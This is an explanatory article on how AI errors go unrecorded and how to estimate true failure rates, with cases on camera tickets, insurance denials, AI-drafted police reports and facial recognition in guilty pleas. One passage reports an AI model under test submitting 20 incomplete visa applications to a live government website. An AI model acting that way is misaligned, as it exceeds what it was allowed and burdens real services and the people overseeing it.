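# Measuring AI errors that never reach a feedback channel

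## What it means for a process to hide an error

AI cameras on New York City buses flagged legally parked cars, and their owners received tickets even though a city employee was supposed to check each video first. One owner, a dermatologist named George Han, got more than ten tickets, fought them in court with little success, and received letters of apology only after a local television station reported the story. The transit agency said about 800 tickets were mistaken, according to Rose (2025) in *Transit systems turn to AI-powered cameras to catch drivers*.

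Until the story broke, a driver who was wrongly fined and paid looked the same in the city's records as a driver who had blocked a bus lane. Most organisations that use AI systems have a similar problem, because they learn about errors mainly from people who object, and many wrong outputs meet no objection. The failure rate they see is lower than the real one, and it can fall even while the system gets worse. Measuring the real rate means tracing the errors that nobody objected to.

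### Errors, ground truth and feedback channels

An output is anything a system produces that a person or another program then acts on, such as a ticket, a denied claim, a chatbot's answer, or a change to a code file. An error is an output that differs from the ground truth, the correct answer for that case as established independently of the system.

Someone with the video and a map of the parking rules can easily establish the ground truth for a parking ticket. Doing so for a denied medical claim may take a physician with the full chart, and two physicians may disagree. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists missing ground truth among the barriers practitioners face. It cites earlier work that found correct labels for a system in use are often "delayed, costly,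 or entirely unavailable".

The number of errors also depends on which output is being judged. Besides the 800 tickets above, New York drivers received about 3,000 during what should have been a 60-day warning period. Many of those cars may well have been in the bus lane, in which case the camera's detection was correct but the ticket was still wrong. The camera company, Hayden AI, said that the trouble "had nothing to do with the AI" and was a matter of configuration. That explanation matters a great deal when counting wrong detections but not when counting wrong tickets, so anyone reporting a failure rate needs to say which output it covers.

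A feedback channel is any route by which an error can reach someone who counts errors, such as an appeal, a complaint, a correction log or an incident report. The surfacing rate is the share of errors that reach a feedback channel.

A case from England, involving automatic speed cameras that no one has described as AI, shows why the words "someone who counts" matter. From 2021, a delay between some variable speed limit signs and the cameras beside them caused drivers to be wrongly recorded as speeding. *Speed enforcement on the Strategic Road Network*, Lightwood's ministerial statement to Parliament from December 2025, reported about 2,650 wrong activations out of roughly 6 million. The transport ministry had heard of the fault that September, after a challenge to a speeding offence. But the road operator, National Highways, had known of an issue since January and missed ten opportunities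 to deal with it, according to the independent review quoted by Ames (2026) in *Cover-up, spin and defensiveness do not breed confidence*. A report that reaches an organisation does not help with measurement if it never gets to someone who counts the errors. National Highways got the figure of 2,650 by analysing its own data once it knew what to look for, not from drivers' complaints. Even that figure may be incomplete, because in November 2026 the government disclosed a potential further fault in the same cameras, and the Home Office decided to revoke their approval.

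Users of AI products have their own reasons for not reporting errors. At the workshops behind the NIST report, one participant expected people to ignore pop-up surveys, or only unhappy users to answer them. Rao and colleagues also cite research suggesting that people may not report a problem if reporting is a burden or they don't know they can. Another participant complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, which is consistent with Han's experience.

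The NIST report also defines post-deployment monitoring. "Post-deployment" is the period after an AI system goes into at least partial working operation, and "monitoring" is any type of measurement, continuous or not, including tracking, evaluation and data collection. This definition covers both a complaint log and a random audit, in which someone checks randomly chosen cases against ground truth, including cases nobody contested. The two can produce very different results for the same system.

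### Observed and true failure rates

The true failure rate is the share of all outputs that are wrong, whether or not anyone noticed. The observed failure rate is the share of all outputs that a feedback channel recorded as wrong. A simple relation connects them:

observed failure rate = (true failure rate × surfacing rate) + false reports

False reports here are correct outputs that the channel recorded as wrong, again as a share of all outputs.

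If a system produces 10,000 outputs and 500 are wrong, its true failure rate is 5%. If 200 of those errors reach a feedback channel, the surfacing rate is 40% and the observed failure rate is 2%, which is 5% times 40%. If the channel also records 50 correct outputs as wrong, because customers complained about correct decisions and clerks logged them as mistakes, the observed rate rises to 2.5%.

The trouble is that an operator usually has only the number on the left. Leaving false reports aside, here are some of the true rates that fit an observed rate of 2%:

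| Surfacing rate | True failure rate | Wrong outputs per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2% | 200 |
| 50% | 4% | 400 |
| 25% | 8% | 800 |
| 10% | 20% | 2,000 |
| 5% | 40% | 4,000 |

If every error surfaces, an observed error rate of 2% means a true rate of 2%. If only a tenth of errors surface, the same observed rate means a true rate of 20%. The observed rate can't distinguish these cases, and a longer complaint log would only make the 2% more precise, leaving the surfacing rate unknown. False reports can also make the observed rate too high. If half of the recorded errors are spurious and all the real ones surface, the true rate is 1%.

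Changes in the observed error rate over time can also mislead. Suppose the true rate rises from 4% to 6% in a year, while a new complaint form that is harder to find cuts the share of errors that surface from 50% to 25%. The observed rate drops from 2% to 1.5%, so the operator reports an improvement.

*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) gives a rough indication of how low surfacing rates get for chatbots. Potts and Sudhof analysed 100,000 exchanges from WildChat, a large collection of conversations between people and chatbots. In 79% of the failures they found, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. Someone who relied on such signs would catch at most 21% of the failures and would have to multiply their count by nearly five to estimate the total. Potts and Sudhof also replaced the original answers, which date from around 2024, with answers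 from three current leading models. Failures became much rarer, but the vast majority of those that remained were still invisible. The true error rate can therefore improve a good deal without a matching improvement in the surfacing rate.

### Five ways to absorb an error

An absorbed error is a wrong output that the surrounding process settles, accepts, repairs or works around without recording it as an error. It can happen in five ways:

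- Settled: the affected person formally closes the matter before anyone tests the output, by paying a fine, say, or by pleading guilty, as Francisco Arteaga did in a New Jersey robbery case that involved a facial recognition match.
- Accepted: the person believes the output, or doubts it but does nothing.
- Repaired by hand: someone corrects the output and moves on without logging the correction.
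- Retried by software: a program tries again until something passes its checks, and only the last attempt counts.
- Credited to a human source: the record names a person as the origin of what the system produced, so that a mistake in it looks like that person's mistake.

Police reports show how one process can hide AI errors in two ways. Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026) describes an AI program in Heber City that drafts reports from body-camera recordings. The program wrote that an officer had turned into a frog, because *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background. A sergeant said the incident taught the department the importance of correcting such drafts. An officer who reads the draft will remove an error that obvious by hand. A wrong street name, or a remark attributed to the wrong bystander, is much easier to miss. If it stays in, it goes into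 the file under the officer's name, and anyone who finds it later will probably think the officer made it.

A silent failure is a software failure during which every automatic indicator still reports success. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) examined public AI incidents and found that in 19 of the 36 that could be verified (53%), no monitoring alert fired, and people found the problem through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. But its sample includes only incidents with documented harm that became public. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of silent failures in a single working AI agent system, has a similar limit, since by its own account it includes only failures that "stopped being silent". Such collections are good evidence that a mechanism exists but poor evidence of how often it operates, because they leave out the failures that stayed hidden.

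### Whether the harm goes away too

Some absorbed errors do no harm to the person they concern. Greece has been testing AI traffic cameras in Athens, with police officers reviewing the flagged cases. According to leaked figures in Carscoops' *AI Cameras Fined Empty Seats For Not Wearing Seatbelts* (2026), officers reviewed about 5,500 of 13,000 flagged cases from April and May and approved only 400. They rejected 3,800 speeding cases because Greek law has no provision for fines based on average speed, not because of software errors. The other 1,300 rejections concerned phones, seatbelts and similar offences, where the software had misidentified dark objects as phones and detected passengers in empty seats. When an officer rejects such a case before a fine is issued, the error takes up police time but doesn't harm the driver.

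When a New York driver paid a wrong ticket, the payment closed the case, and the driver would have stayed out of pocket if the agency had not later voided the tickets and refunded the money. In England the harm included points on people's licences. A useful test is whether the affected person got the correct outcome, and whether they got it before the error harmed them. Han eventually got the correct outcome, but only after the error had done harm.

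The observed failure rate does not distinguish these situations, because an unlogged repair and an unjust fine that someone quietly pays lower it by the same amount. The difference matters to anyone judging a deployment. Repaired errors are still worth measuring, because they stay harmless only as long as people keep repairing them. If the Athens police stopped reviewing, errors that now take up officers' time would become fines, even though the cameras had not changed. Reviewers also don't guarantee that errors are caught. New York's reviewers let hundreds of wrong tickets through, and the city's transportation department declined to say why. It therefore makes sense to keep two error rates, one for what the system flags and one for what reaches the public.

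### An insurer with 10,000 denials

A hypothetical insurer's system denies 10,000 claims in a year. Patients appeal 1,000 of those denials, and the insurer's reviewers overturn 800.

These numbers are close to real ones. Medicare Advantage is the private-plan side of the US public insurance programme for older people. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, from the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of denied requests for advance approval of treatment that year, and that insurers partly or fully overturned 80.7% of the appealed denials. These figures cover all denials, whether or not AI was involved. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain*, which uses newer data and a different set of metrics, puts the share overturned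 at 67% for Medicare Advantage and 47% for Medicaid managed care, the private plans within the US programme for people on low incomes.

Two percentages come straight out of the example, and people easily mistake either for the failure rate of the system.

The first is the overturn rate, the share of appealed decisions that reviewers reverse, which is 800 out of 1,000, or 80%. A patient can use it to estimate their chance of winning an appeal, though past appellants may have had stronger cases. The second is the observed failure rate, the share of all denials that the insurer already knows from appeals were wrong, which is 800 out of 10,000, or 8%.

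Neither 8% nor 80% is the true failure rate, because nobody has checked the 9,000 denials that went unappealed. The rate would be 8% only if all of those denials were correct, and 80% only if they were wrong exactly as often as the appealed ones. But patients and doctors presumably choose which denials to appeal based partly on their chances of winning. Both figures also depend on the reviewers having been right in all 1,000 appeals. A reviewer may uphold a bad denial, or overturn one that was reasonable until the doctor sent in a missing record.

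Readers could make a similar mistake by treating the 10% appeal rate as the surfacing rate, which is 800 divided by the unknown number of wrong denials. A random audit of the unappealed denials would provide an estimate of that number, while the appeal figures alone can only put bounds on it.

The example covers only denials. The same system presumably also approves some claims it should have refused, and no patient will appeal those.

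Greece is currently using an overturn rate as evidence of reliability, which the rate can't establish. Officially, the authorities confirmed 2,453 camera fines between late March and late May, though this is hard to reconcile with the leaked figure of 400 approvals over much the same period. Drivers objected to 420 of the fines, and the state accepted 52 objections, about 12%, mostly for medical emergencies. Carscoops reports that the government has cited that low share as a sign that the system is reliable. But the share covers only the fines drivers contested. Accepted objections amount to 2% of all fines, but this figure is no more informative, because 2,033 fines drew no objection and neither rate shows how many of those were wrong.

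## Tracing what happens to each output and which errors get recorded

Some Greek drivers who did not object to their camera fines presumably paid because the fine was correct, others because objecting was too much trouble, and some may never have opened the letter. Anyone estimating how many uncontested outputs were wrong must first find out what happened to those outputs and what traces remain. This takes patience and access to the people who use the system, but no statistics.

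### The procedure

Start with one kind of output and follow it until nobody will act on it again.

1. List every way the output can end, including the dull ones. People use it as it is, correct it, throw it away, ask for another, or never read it.
2. For each end, name everyone who could notice an error there.
3. Estimate what noticing would cost each of them, and what reporting would cost on top.
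4. Find out whether they know that AI was involved. Defendants, for example, don't always learn that facial recognition led the police to them.
5. Write down what record remains, who holds it and when they delete it.
6. Mark the ends that leave no record of an error.

Keeping a record of an output doesn't mean that any error in it has been recorded. A signed letter with a wrong dose looks like every other letter in the file. An auditor can still check the output later if both the original and the evidence behind it survive, so it is useful to record which outcomes preserve both.

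Written policies describe what is supposed to happen to outputs, so it helps to pick about twenty recent outputs and trace what happened to each with the people who handled it. Some uses won't appear in any policy. Rao and colleagues quote a workshop participant whose problem was "not knowing who's using what systems where", because employees may put work through their own AI accounts.

Suppose a clinic has an AI tool that listens to appointments and drafts a letter to the patient's family doctor. A specialist reads and signs each draft, and the clinic then deletes the draft and the recording.

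| How the draft ends | Who could notice an error | What noticing costs them | Do they know AI was involved? | What remains | Error on the clinic's records? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist throws it away and writes the letter | Specialist | A quick read | Yes | A log entry that the tool ran | No |
| Specialist asks for new drafts until one will do | Specialist | A quick read of each | Yes | Several log entries | No |
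| Specialist corrects it and signs | Specialist | Close reading and a good memory of the appointment | Yes | The signed letter | No |
| Specialist signs it with an error that nobody notices | Family doctor, patient | Comparing the letter with what was said | Rarely | The signed letter | No |
| Family doctor notices an error and works around it | Family doctor | A phone call to the patient | Rarely | Perhaps a note at another practice | No |
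| Patient complains and the clinic amends the letter | Patient | Getting the letter, understanding it, complaining | Rarely | A complaint and two versions of the letter | Yes, probably as the specialist's mistake |
| An error harms the patient and the clinic investigates | Investigators | Weeks of work | Only if they ask how the specialist wrote the letter | An incident file | Yes, possibly as the specialist's mistake |

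The specialists are best placed to notice errors, but none of the errors they notice are recorded. The clinic hears mainly from patients, who have to work hardest to find a mistake and seldom know that software wrote the first version.

It also helps to count how many outputs end each way. Suppose the tool drafts 1,000 letters in a month. Specialists throw away 50 drafts, replace 100, correct 500 and sign 350 unchanged, and patients later complain about 3 errors. The observed failure rate is 0.3%, although specialists rejected or changed 65% of the drafts. The 65% isn't the failure rate either, since many corrections are matters of taste. The 350 unchanged letters could contain the errors that matter most, because any errors in them reached the family doctor. If the clinic kept its drafts and recordings for one month, a second physician could check a sample from every group.

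### Why the records are missing

The clinic's records have gaps partly because drafts are deleted, but keeping the drafts would not close all of them. The vendor's log may contain what the tool produced, while the clinic's system holds what the specialist signed. Someone has to compare the two to see what changed, and often nobody has access to both.

Rao and colleagues drew their findings from three workshops in April and May 2025 and from 87 papers. The obstacles they list include missing ground truth and logging across infrastructure that many parties run. They cite work in which developers, hosts and providers each had only partial information about a system in use. Even companies that want to share their information can find it difficult, because activity logs may contain personal data and vendors have often promised their business customers privacy.

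People who notice an error may not report it. A specialist who corrects a wrong dose has already solved the immediate problem, while reporting it takes another few minutes and mostly benefits other people. Organisations have similar disincentives, and Rao and colleagues name competitive pressure, administrative burden and the low priority of sharing information with the rest of the industry. Even people willing to report an error may not know where to do so. One participant asked, "Where do I report model behavior vs traditional security vulnerabilities?"

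Rao and colleagues collected accounts from practitioners and the literature. These accounts are decent evidence that these obstacles are widespread, but they can't show how many errors each obstacle hides.

### Police reports written with Draft One

Axon, which dominates the US market for police body cameras, sells a tool called Draft One that drafts police reports. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes the process. Software transcribes the audio from an officer's body camera. The officer selects the recording, enters the type of incident and can type or dictate extra details. Draft One then writes a narrative for the officer to edit. Before submitting the report, the officer types their name under a statement that they have reviewed it in detail and believe it is accurate.

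The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that opposes AI-written police reports, investigated Draft One in July 2025 using public records and Axon's manuals. It found that the tool saved neither the first draft nor any later version. Once an officer had pasted the text into the department's own records system and closed the window, the draft was gone, and no one could tell which words were the software's and which were the officer's.

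At a roundtable, an Axon product manager said the company didn't store Draft One's original drafts "by design", because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police customers and attorneys' offices. An Axon spokesperson quoted in Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used* later gave a different reason, saying that Draft One mirrors ordinary police practice, in which departments save only the final, approved report.

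As EFF points out, a Draft One report has two contributors, the officer and the tool, whereas an officer revising a document in a word processor is changing their own words. Axon may well be right about ordinary practice, but measuring the tool's errors requires the draft. Without it, a false statement in the final report could have come from either contributor, and there is no record of false statements the officer removed.

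EFF also found that departments had trouble identifying which reports involved the tool. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not produce a list. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office could, because it required a disclosure in every such report, and a keyword search found more than 3,000 between December 2024 and March 2025. Axon was also tracking which reports used Draft One. When police in Frederick, Colorado, struggled to answer a journalist's request, the company exported the list they needed before they could start counting.

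Some of this has changed. The May 2026 version of Axon's guide describes a usage report that covers all of a department's users, and a feature, planned for December 2025, that retains original drafts. The feature is off by default and saves only the unedited first version. The system doesn't store the details that an officer typed or dictated beforehand, although the audit trail shows whether there were any. So if a retained draft contains a claim that nobody made on the recording, an auditor may not be able to tell whether the software invented it or the officer supplied it.

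The guide also reveals several ends that a quick list would probably miss:

- An officer who discards a draft gets a survey asking why. Axon uses the answers to improve the product, so this feedback channel leads to the vendor, and a department that wants the answers would have to ask for them.
- In one version of the product, an officer can copy a draft in pieces of up to 250 characters, and can take as much as half of it before having to sign anything. The log then shows a request for a draft but no signature.
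- Departments can block the tool for certain kinds of incident. An officer who runs into the block can change the incident type and try again. The audit trail does capture this, for anyone who looks.

Checking a draft against the evidence can also be hard. When a department creates a new user role, people in that role can read transcripts but can't play the recordings until an administrator allows it, so they can compare the draft only with the transcript it came from. If the transcription software got a name wrong, the same wrong name will appear in both.

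After the officer signs the report, the people who could notice an error are supervisors, prosecutors, defence lawyers and anyone it describes. They may not know that AI was involved, and many cases end before anyone tests the report's accuracy. "Too often, police narratives become the default truth," Kate Chatfield of the California Public Defenders Association said in a California State Senate press release supporting a law on the subject.

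The state enacted that law, SB 524, on 10 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB524*. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 524*, a police report written fully or partly with AI must disclose this and name the program. The officer must sign the report to verify that its facts are correct. The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report, along with an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which footage was used.

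A California department that uses Draft One therefore has to turn on draft retention. It also has to be careful with a setting that deletes drafts when the underlying evidence expires, because the report may have to be kept longer than the evidence. A department in a place with no such law can leave the default settings unchanged and keep no drafts.

SB 524 makes it possible to measure errors in the drafts, which is a big improvement on July 2025, though it doesn't require anyone to compare drafts with reports or count errors. A department could now draw a random sample of reports and compare each first draft with the final version and the recording. Differences between the draft and the final version would show what officers changed, though some changes only add things that nobody said aloud. The recording would help expose errors that officers left in. There may be no recording for drafts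 that officers generated from their notes alone.

### Incident databases and company filings

An error missing from an organisation's own records might still be reported publicly. Volunteers, researchers and international bodies keep databases of AI incidents, the best known of which is the AI Incident Database. It relies on public media reports, so the true number of incidents is probably higher, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*. Incidents enter the database when journalists find them interesting enough to report, so an AI's claim that an officer turned into a frog is much more likely to be included than a wrong street name.

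US-listed companies must also tell investors about material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) tested whether known incidents appear in the companies' filings. They took 1,389 incidents from the database, dated 2019 to 2026, and could match 307 of them to 21 US-listed companies. For each matched incident, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports over the following 12 months.

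Four of the 307 incidents (1.3%) appeared in a filing that identified the event. Three more appeared only through a legal consequence, such as a lawsuit. For another 278, the company had described a similar technology or a similar harm in general terms, but only 84 of those passages matched both the technology and the harm. The incidents that appeared in filings tended to have cost a lot of money or led to formal legal proceedings. Zillow's, for instance, had an impact of about $304 million.

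The search seems sound. Chincholikar and Chawla read every relevant filing in full for 40 of the incidents they had coded as undisclosed, and found no disclosures they had missed. They don't accuse the companies of breaking the law, since a real incident may not be material.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar result with a larger collection of incidents, 9,001 from three databases. Company filings from both before and after the incident were found for 1,901 of them. The companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of these. Half of the incidents involved a type of risk that the company disclosed neither beforehand nor in its next filing. Filings covered the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the press or democratic processes. The two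 studies draw partly on the same database, so they are not fully independent.

The 1.3% figure is the share of already publicised incidents that surfaced a second time, in one kind of document, so it is not a surfacing rate for all failures. Chincholikar and Chawla state that failures which companies resolved quietly are largely absent from their data. More than three quarters of their incidents involve four companies: Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft. Someone assessing a drafting tool at a clinic can therefore conclude little more than that a vendor's filings are no evidence of a low failure rate when they mention no AI failures.

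### Legal duties to monitor and report

As of September 2026, AI developers had no broad duty under US law to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models to the public, according to *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026). The US also had no central database of AI incidents when *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) compared AI with aviation and medical devices, which have federal systems for tracking failures.

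The White House has since moved towards a channel for reporting AI incidents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how an Anthropic model under test submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website, an incident that Anthropic itself reported. In October 2026 the government's new AI task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put a defence official in charge of designing the process. Such a channel may well capture similar incidents, but it is unlikely to record a wrong dose that a specialist corrected.

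The European Union's AI Act formally requires more. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on their performance throughout the systems' lifetime. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, which include death or serious harm to health, serious damage to property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Providers normally have 15 days to report after becoming aware of an incident, and less time for deaths and widespread harm. Allmendinger and colleagues note that the reports go to the authorities and not to the public.

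The dates need checking for each system. The Act as adopted in 2024 scheduled these duties for 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, for many uses until December 2027 at the latest. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents since August 2025.

People already disagree about where the threshold lies. Hennis (2026), in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*, judged that an episode of misbehaviour involving OpenAI and a wiki fell below it. A day later, Hennis's *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* described a report that OpenAI had filed although the Act may not have required it.

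The bigger obstacle for absorbed errors is that the deadline starts only when somebody is "aware" of the incident, so an error that nobody noticed never triggers a report, however much harm it did. Article 72 is more promising because a provider could meet it partly by checking uncontested outputs against ground truth. But it does not require a random audit, and a provider might try to meet it with data from complaints and automatic alerts.

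### Why a count of incidents is not a rate

About 0.04% of the English speed cameras' activations were wrong. The road operator could calculate this rate because it had counts of both the wrong activations and all activations. An incident database has only something like the first count, because nobody reports to it how many outputs the systems produced without incident.

Suppose one drafting tool appears in ten incidents and a rival in two. If the first produced 10 million documents and the second 100,000, the rival has 20 times as many incidents per document. That comparison is fair only if journalists are equally likely to learn of errors in both tools. A rising count over the years could likewise reflect worse systems, wider use or more attentive reporters.

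The number of incidents doesn't measure the number of errors either. Allmendinger and colleagues, following the AI Incident Database, count each harmful event or continuing episode, along with any lawsuits that follow, as one incident. Under that rule, New York's 800 mistaken bus-lane tickets would count as one incident, as would a single wrongful arrest.

Surveys of organisations usually report the share of organisations that had an AI failure, when the share of outputs that were wrong is needed. According to a BSI Group study summarised in *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias* (Mills, 2026), three in four businesses had an AI failure in the past year, and fewer than half had a formal process for managing incidents. In that 75%, a firm with one bad output in a million counts the same as a firm whose tool fails every morning. A firm that doesn't track failures may also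 sincerely answer that it had none.

Incident databases are more useful at the start of tracing, when someone is listing the possible outcomes for an output. That person can read the entries for similar systems and look for outcomes missing from the list.

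## Criminal cases that end in guilty pleas before the evidence is tested

About 95% of US criminal cases end in a plea bargain, according to *Guilty until Proven Innocent* (Miller, Heaton and Sturges, 2023), a report from the Quattrone Center, a criminal justice research group at the University of Pennsylvania. A plea closes the case before trial, where someone would normally test the evidence. If a facial recognition search led police to the wrong person and that person pleads guilty, the court's records look the same as they would if the search had been right.

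A guilty plea is not reliable ground truth for counting errors. Most people who admit a crime presumably committed it, but innocent people plead guilty too, often for understandable reasons.

### Why an innocent person may plead guilty

Suppose a prosecutor offers an innocent defendant 30 days in jail in return for a guilty plea. At trial, the defendant would have a 20% chance of being convicted and sentenced to two years. The expected sentence at trial is therefore 146 days (20% of 730), compared with 30 days for the plea. Counting only days served, the plea is the better choice whenever the chance of conviction is above about 4%.

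That doesn't count time in jail awaiting trial. If the defendant can't pay bail and the trial is 90 days away, they will spend 90 days in jail even if they are acquitted. If those days count towards any sentence, the average time in jail for a defendant who goes to trial rises to 218 days (20% of 730 plus 80% of 90). Even a defendant who was certain of acquittal would get home 60 days sooner by pleading guilty.

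This calculation leaves out the criminal record, the possible loss of a job, and how much people hate admitting to something they didn't do, all of which make a trial more attractive. But many people would give up a lot to avoid even a small risk of a long sentence. So the calculation can't be used to predict what a given defendant will do, but it shows that an innocent person can plead guilty without being confused or badly advised. Miller and colleagues also cite research by Heaton, which found that detention before trial makes innocent people significantly more likely to plead guilty.

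Police in New Jersey arrested Nijeer Parks after a false facial recognition match. Biometric Update's *NJ man wrongfully arrested based on facial recognition sues police and prosecutors* reports that prosecutors offered him six years in prison for a guilty plea and said they would otherwise seek 20. Considering only expected years in prison, the plea was the better choice if Parks thought his chance of conviction was above 30%. But he had got out on bail after 10 days and was spending his life savings on his defence. A judge demanded evidence beyond the match, and prosecutors dropped the charges a few months later. If Parks had taken the offer, probably no one would have counted the match as an error.

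Cody Gregg, a homeless man in Oklahoma City, pleaded guilty after a police chemical test kit indicated that his white powder was cocaine. He had spent weeks in jail because he couldn't pay $50,000 bail. He thought a plea would help him get out, but he received a 15-year sentence. Two months later, a laboratory found no illegal drug in the powder. Gregg told the judge that it was powdered milk from a food pantry.

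### State v. Arteaga

On 29 November 2019, a man with a handgun robbed a store in West New York, New Jersey, struck an employee with the gun and left with $8,950. According to the New Jersey Appellate Division's opinion in *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023), detectives sent a still from surveillance video to a state intelligence centre, which found no match and offered to try again with a better image. The detectives sent the raw footage to the New York Police Department instead. A detective there captured a new still, compared it with the department's databases and offered a photo of Francisco Arteaga as a "possible match".

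The New Jersey detectives then made two photo arrays, each containing Arteaga's photo and photos of five other people. The employee and the store's manager both picked out Arteaga. The manager had not been there during the robbery, but she had watched the footage and thought she recognised the robber from an earlier visit.

Arteaga said he had never been to New Jersey. He told police that he had spent the day with relatives in Westchester County, New York, where a friend of his aunt had seen him. The friend died of COVID-19 before he could confirm this, according to the New Jersey Monitor's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024).

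When Arteaga's lawyers learned that facial recognition had played a part, they asked for 13 items. These included the software's name and source code, any edits to the image and the analyst's qualifications. They also asked for the software's error rates, with documentation of whether those came from tests or real use. Prosecutors supplied two items, the matched photo and the list of leading candidates, both with confidence scores.

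In May 2022 the trial judge refused to order the state to hand over the remaining items, reasoning that the software had only contributed a photo and that the witnesses had given police grounds for an arrest. The Appellate Division reversed in June 2023 and ordered the state to hand them over. It reasoned that a wrong match could also make the witnesses' identifications unreliable, because a photo array built around one "would leave the witness with no actual perpetrator to choose". It still allowed prosecutors to use the identifications at trial.

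Prosecutors did not appeal, but then said they couldn't provide the details, largely because police in another state had made the match. By then Arteaga had been in jail for nearly four years without a trial. He pleaded guilty in return for "an almost time-served sentence" (Sellitti and Lerer, 2025, *Brief on Behalf of Amicus Curiae the New Jersey Office of the Public Defender*). He told the New Jersey Monitor that he did it to go home to his children.

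No court tested whether Arteaga committed the robbery, so the match may have been right or wrong. The AI Incident Database nevertheless records the match as a misidentification, while the court's records contain a conviction. Anyone estimating an error rate should put the case in a third category, for outputs whose correctness nobody has established. Such cases should not be left out, because pleas are so common that the remaining cases would be few and unrepresentative.

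The 2023 ruling helped some people. Arteaga says a stranger hugged and thanked him in a courthouse holding cell because the ruling had led to the man's release. But Lerer, who heads the forensic science unit at the public defender's office, told the New Jersey Monitor that prosecutors in other cases were also claiming to have no information about the software.

In June 2026 the New Jersey Supreme Court settled part of the dispute. Justice Fasciale, writing for a unanimous court in *State v. Tybear Miles* (2026), held that prosecutors must disclose which facial recognition tools police used and how they used them. The court expects this basic information, which includes publicly available documentation of error rates, to be the minimum in most cases. Disclosure of the 13 items is no longer automatic, and a defendant who wants the source code has to show a particular need for it. Public error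 rates often come from controlled tests, so they may be a poor guide to how often the software misleads detectives working from grainy video.

The Miles case, a murder prosecution that is still open, shows, as the bus-lane tickets do, that an error rate depends on which output it covers: the top candidate, the whole list, or the person police went on to investigate. Police had searched with an Instagram photo of a man known as "Fat Daddy". One search returned ten candidates, with Tybear Miles in eighth place. Another returned five photos of Miles in the first five places, followed by five other people. If Miles is the man in the photo, the first search counts as an error only when judged by its top candidate, because he was on the list. If he isn't, an officer also chose the wrong person from the lists.

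### How a match becomes an eyewitness identification

Arteaga's lawyers knew about the search, but many defence lawyers don't, because the file they receive mentions only the eyewitness. In *Witness-Washing Facial Recognition Technology*, an article in the *Denver Law Review*, Rouse (2025) describes how this happens. Police run an image through the software, and a detective shows one of the resulting photos to a witness, who identifies the person. Prosecutors then credit the software's output to a human source by presenting the identification as an ordinary human judgement and not mentioning the software.

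Hidden uses are hard to document, and Rouse's best example became known only because Florida lets defendants question witnesses under oath before trial. Undercover detectives there had bought crack cocaine and photographed the seller. An analyst ran the photo through facial recognition software, which marked a picture of a man named Lynch with one star. The analyst didn't know what the star meant or how many stars were possible when Lynch's lawyer questioned her. At trial, a detective testified that he had obtained Lynch's name through investigation, looked at pictures in a "known database" and recognised the seller.

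The usual defence of this practice is that the software only gives police a lead and the real evidence comes later. A Maryland appeals court took this view in *Geiger v. State* (2017), writing that "[r]eliability does not matter" because the computer's identification was not itself evidence in court. The argument is fair when the later evidence is independent of the lead. If police find the stolen money in the suspect's flat, it makes little difference how they got the address.

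An eyewitness identification made after a facial recognition search is not independent in this way. Rouse compares a photo array to an experiment. When a witness picks the suspect, the natural explanation is that the witness has seen this person before. That is reasonable if police chose the suspect for another reason, such as a tip, because an innocent suspect would rarely look much like the robber. But facial recognition software searches a large database for people who look like the robber, so an innocent person it finds is likely to be a close lookalike, and a witness may well pick them. For the same reason, two witnesses who both choose the software's candidate provide much less than two independent confirmations.

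Detroit police relied on such an identification in February 2023 when they arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking. She was eight months pregnant, and the victim had indicated that the carjacker was not pregnant. Woodruff spent eleven hours in jail, and prosecutors took a month to drop the case. *Facial recognition technology keeps making the same mistakes*, by INCLO, an international network of civil liberties groups, reports that police had put at least seven of the people known to have been wrongly arrested into photo line-ups because the software flagged them. These cases show that a witness can fail to stop a bad match, but not how often, because when a witness rejects a bad match, there is usually no wrongful arrest to record.

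Rouse describes the mechanism convincingly, but the article's figures for its scale are much weaker. Rouse asserts that prosecutors have presented tens or hundreds of thousands of cases in this way. The evidence is mostly search counts: about 8,000 a month at one point in Pinellas County, Florida, and at least 22,000 by New York's police between 2016 and 2019. Many searches presumably lead nowhere, and some lead to cases in which prosecutors do disclose them. Rouse also acknowledges that no one can currently determine how many cases are affected. By 2025, appeals courts had examined police use of facial recognition in only three decisions, and had not evaluated its reliability in any of them.

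### Arrests, disclosure and the count of known mistakes

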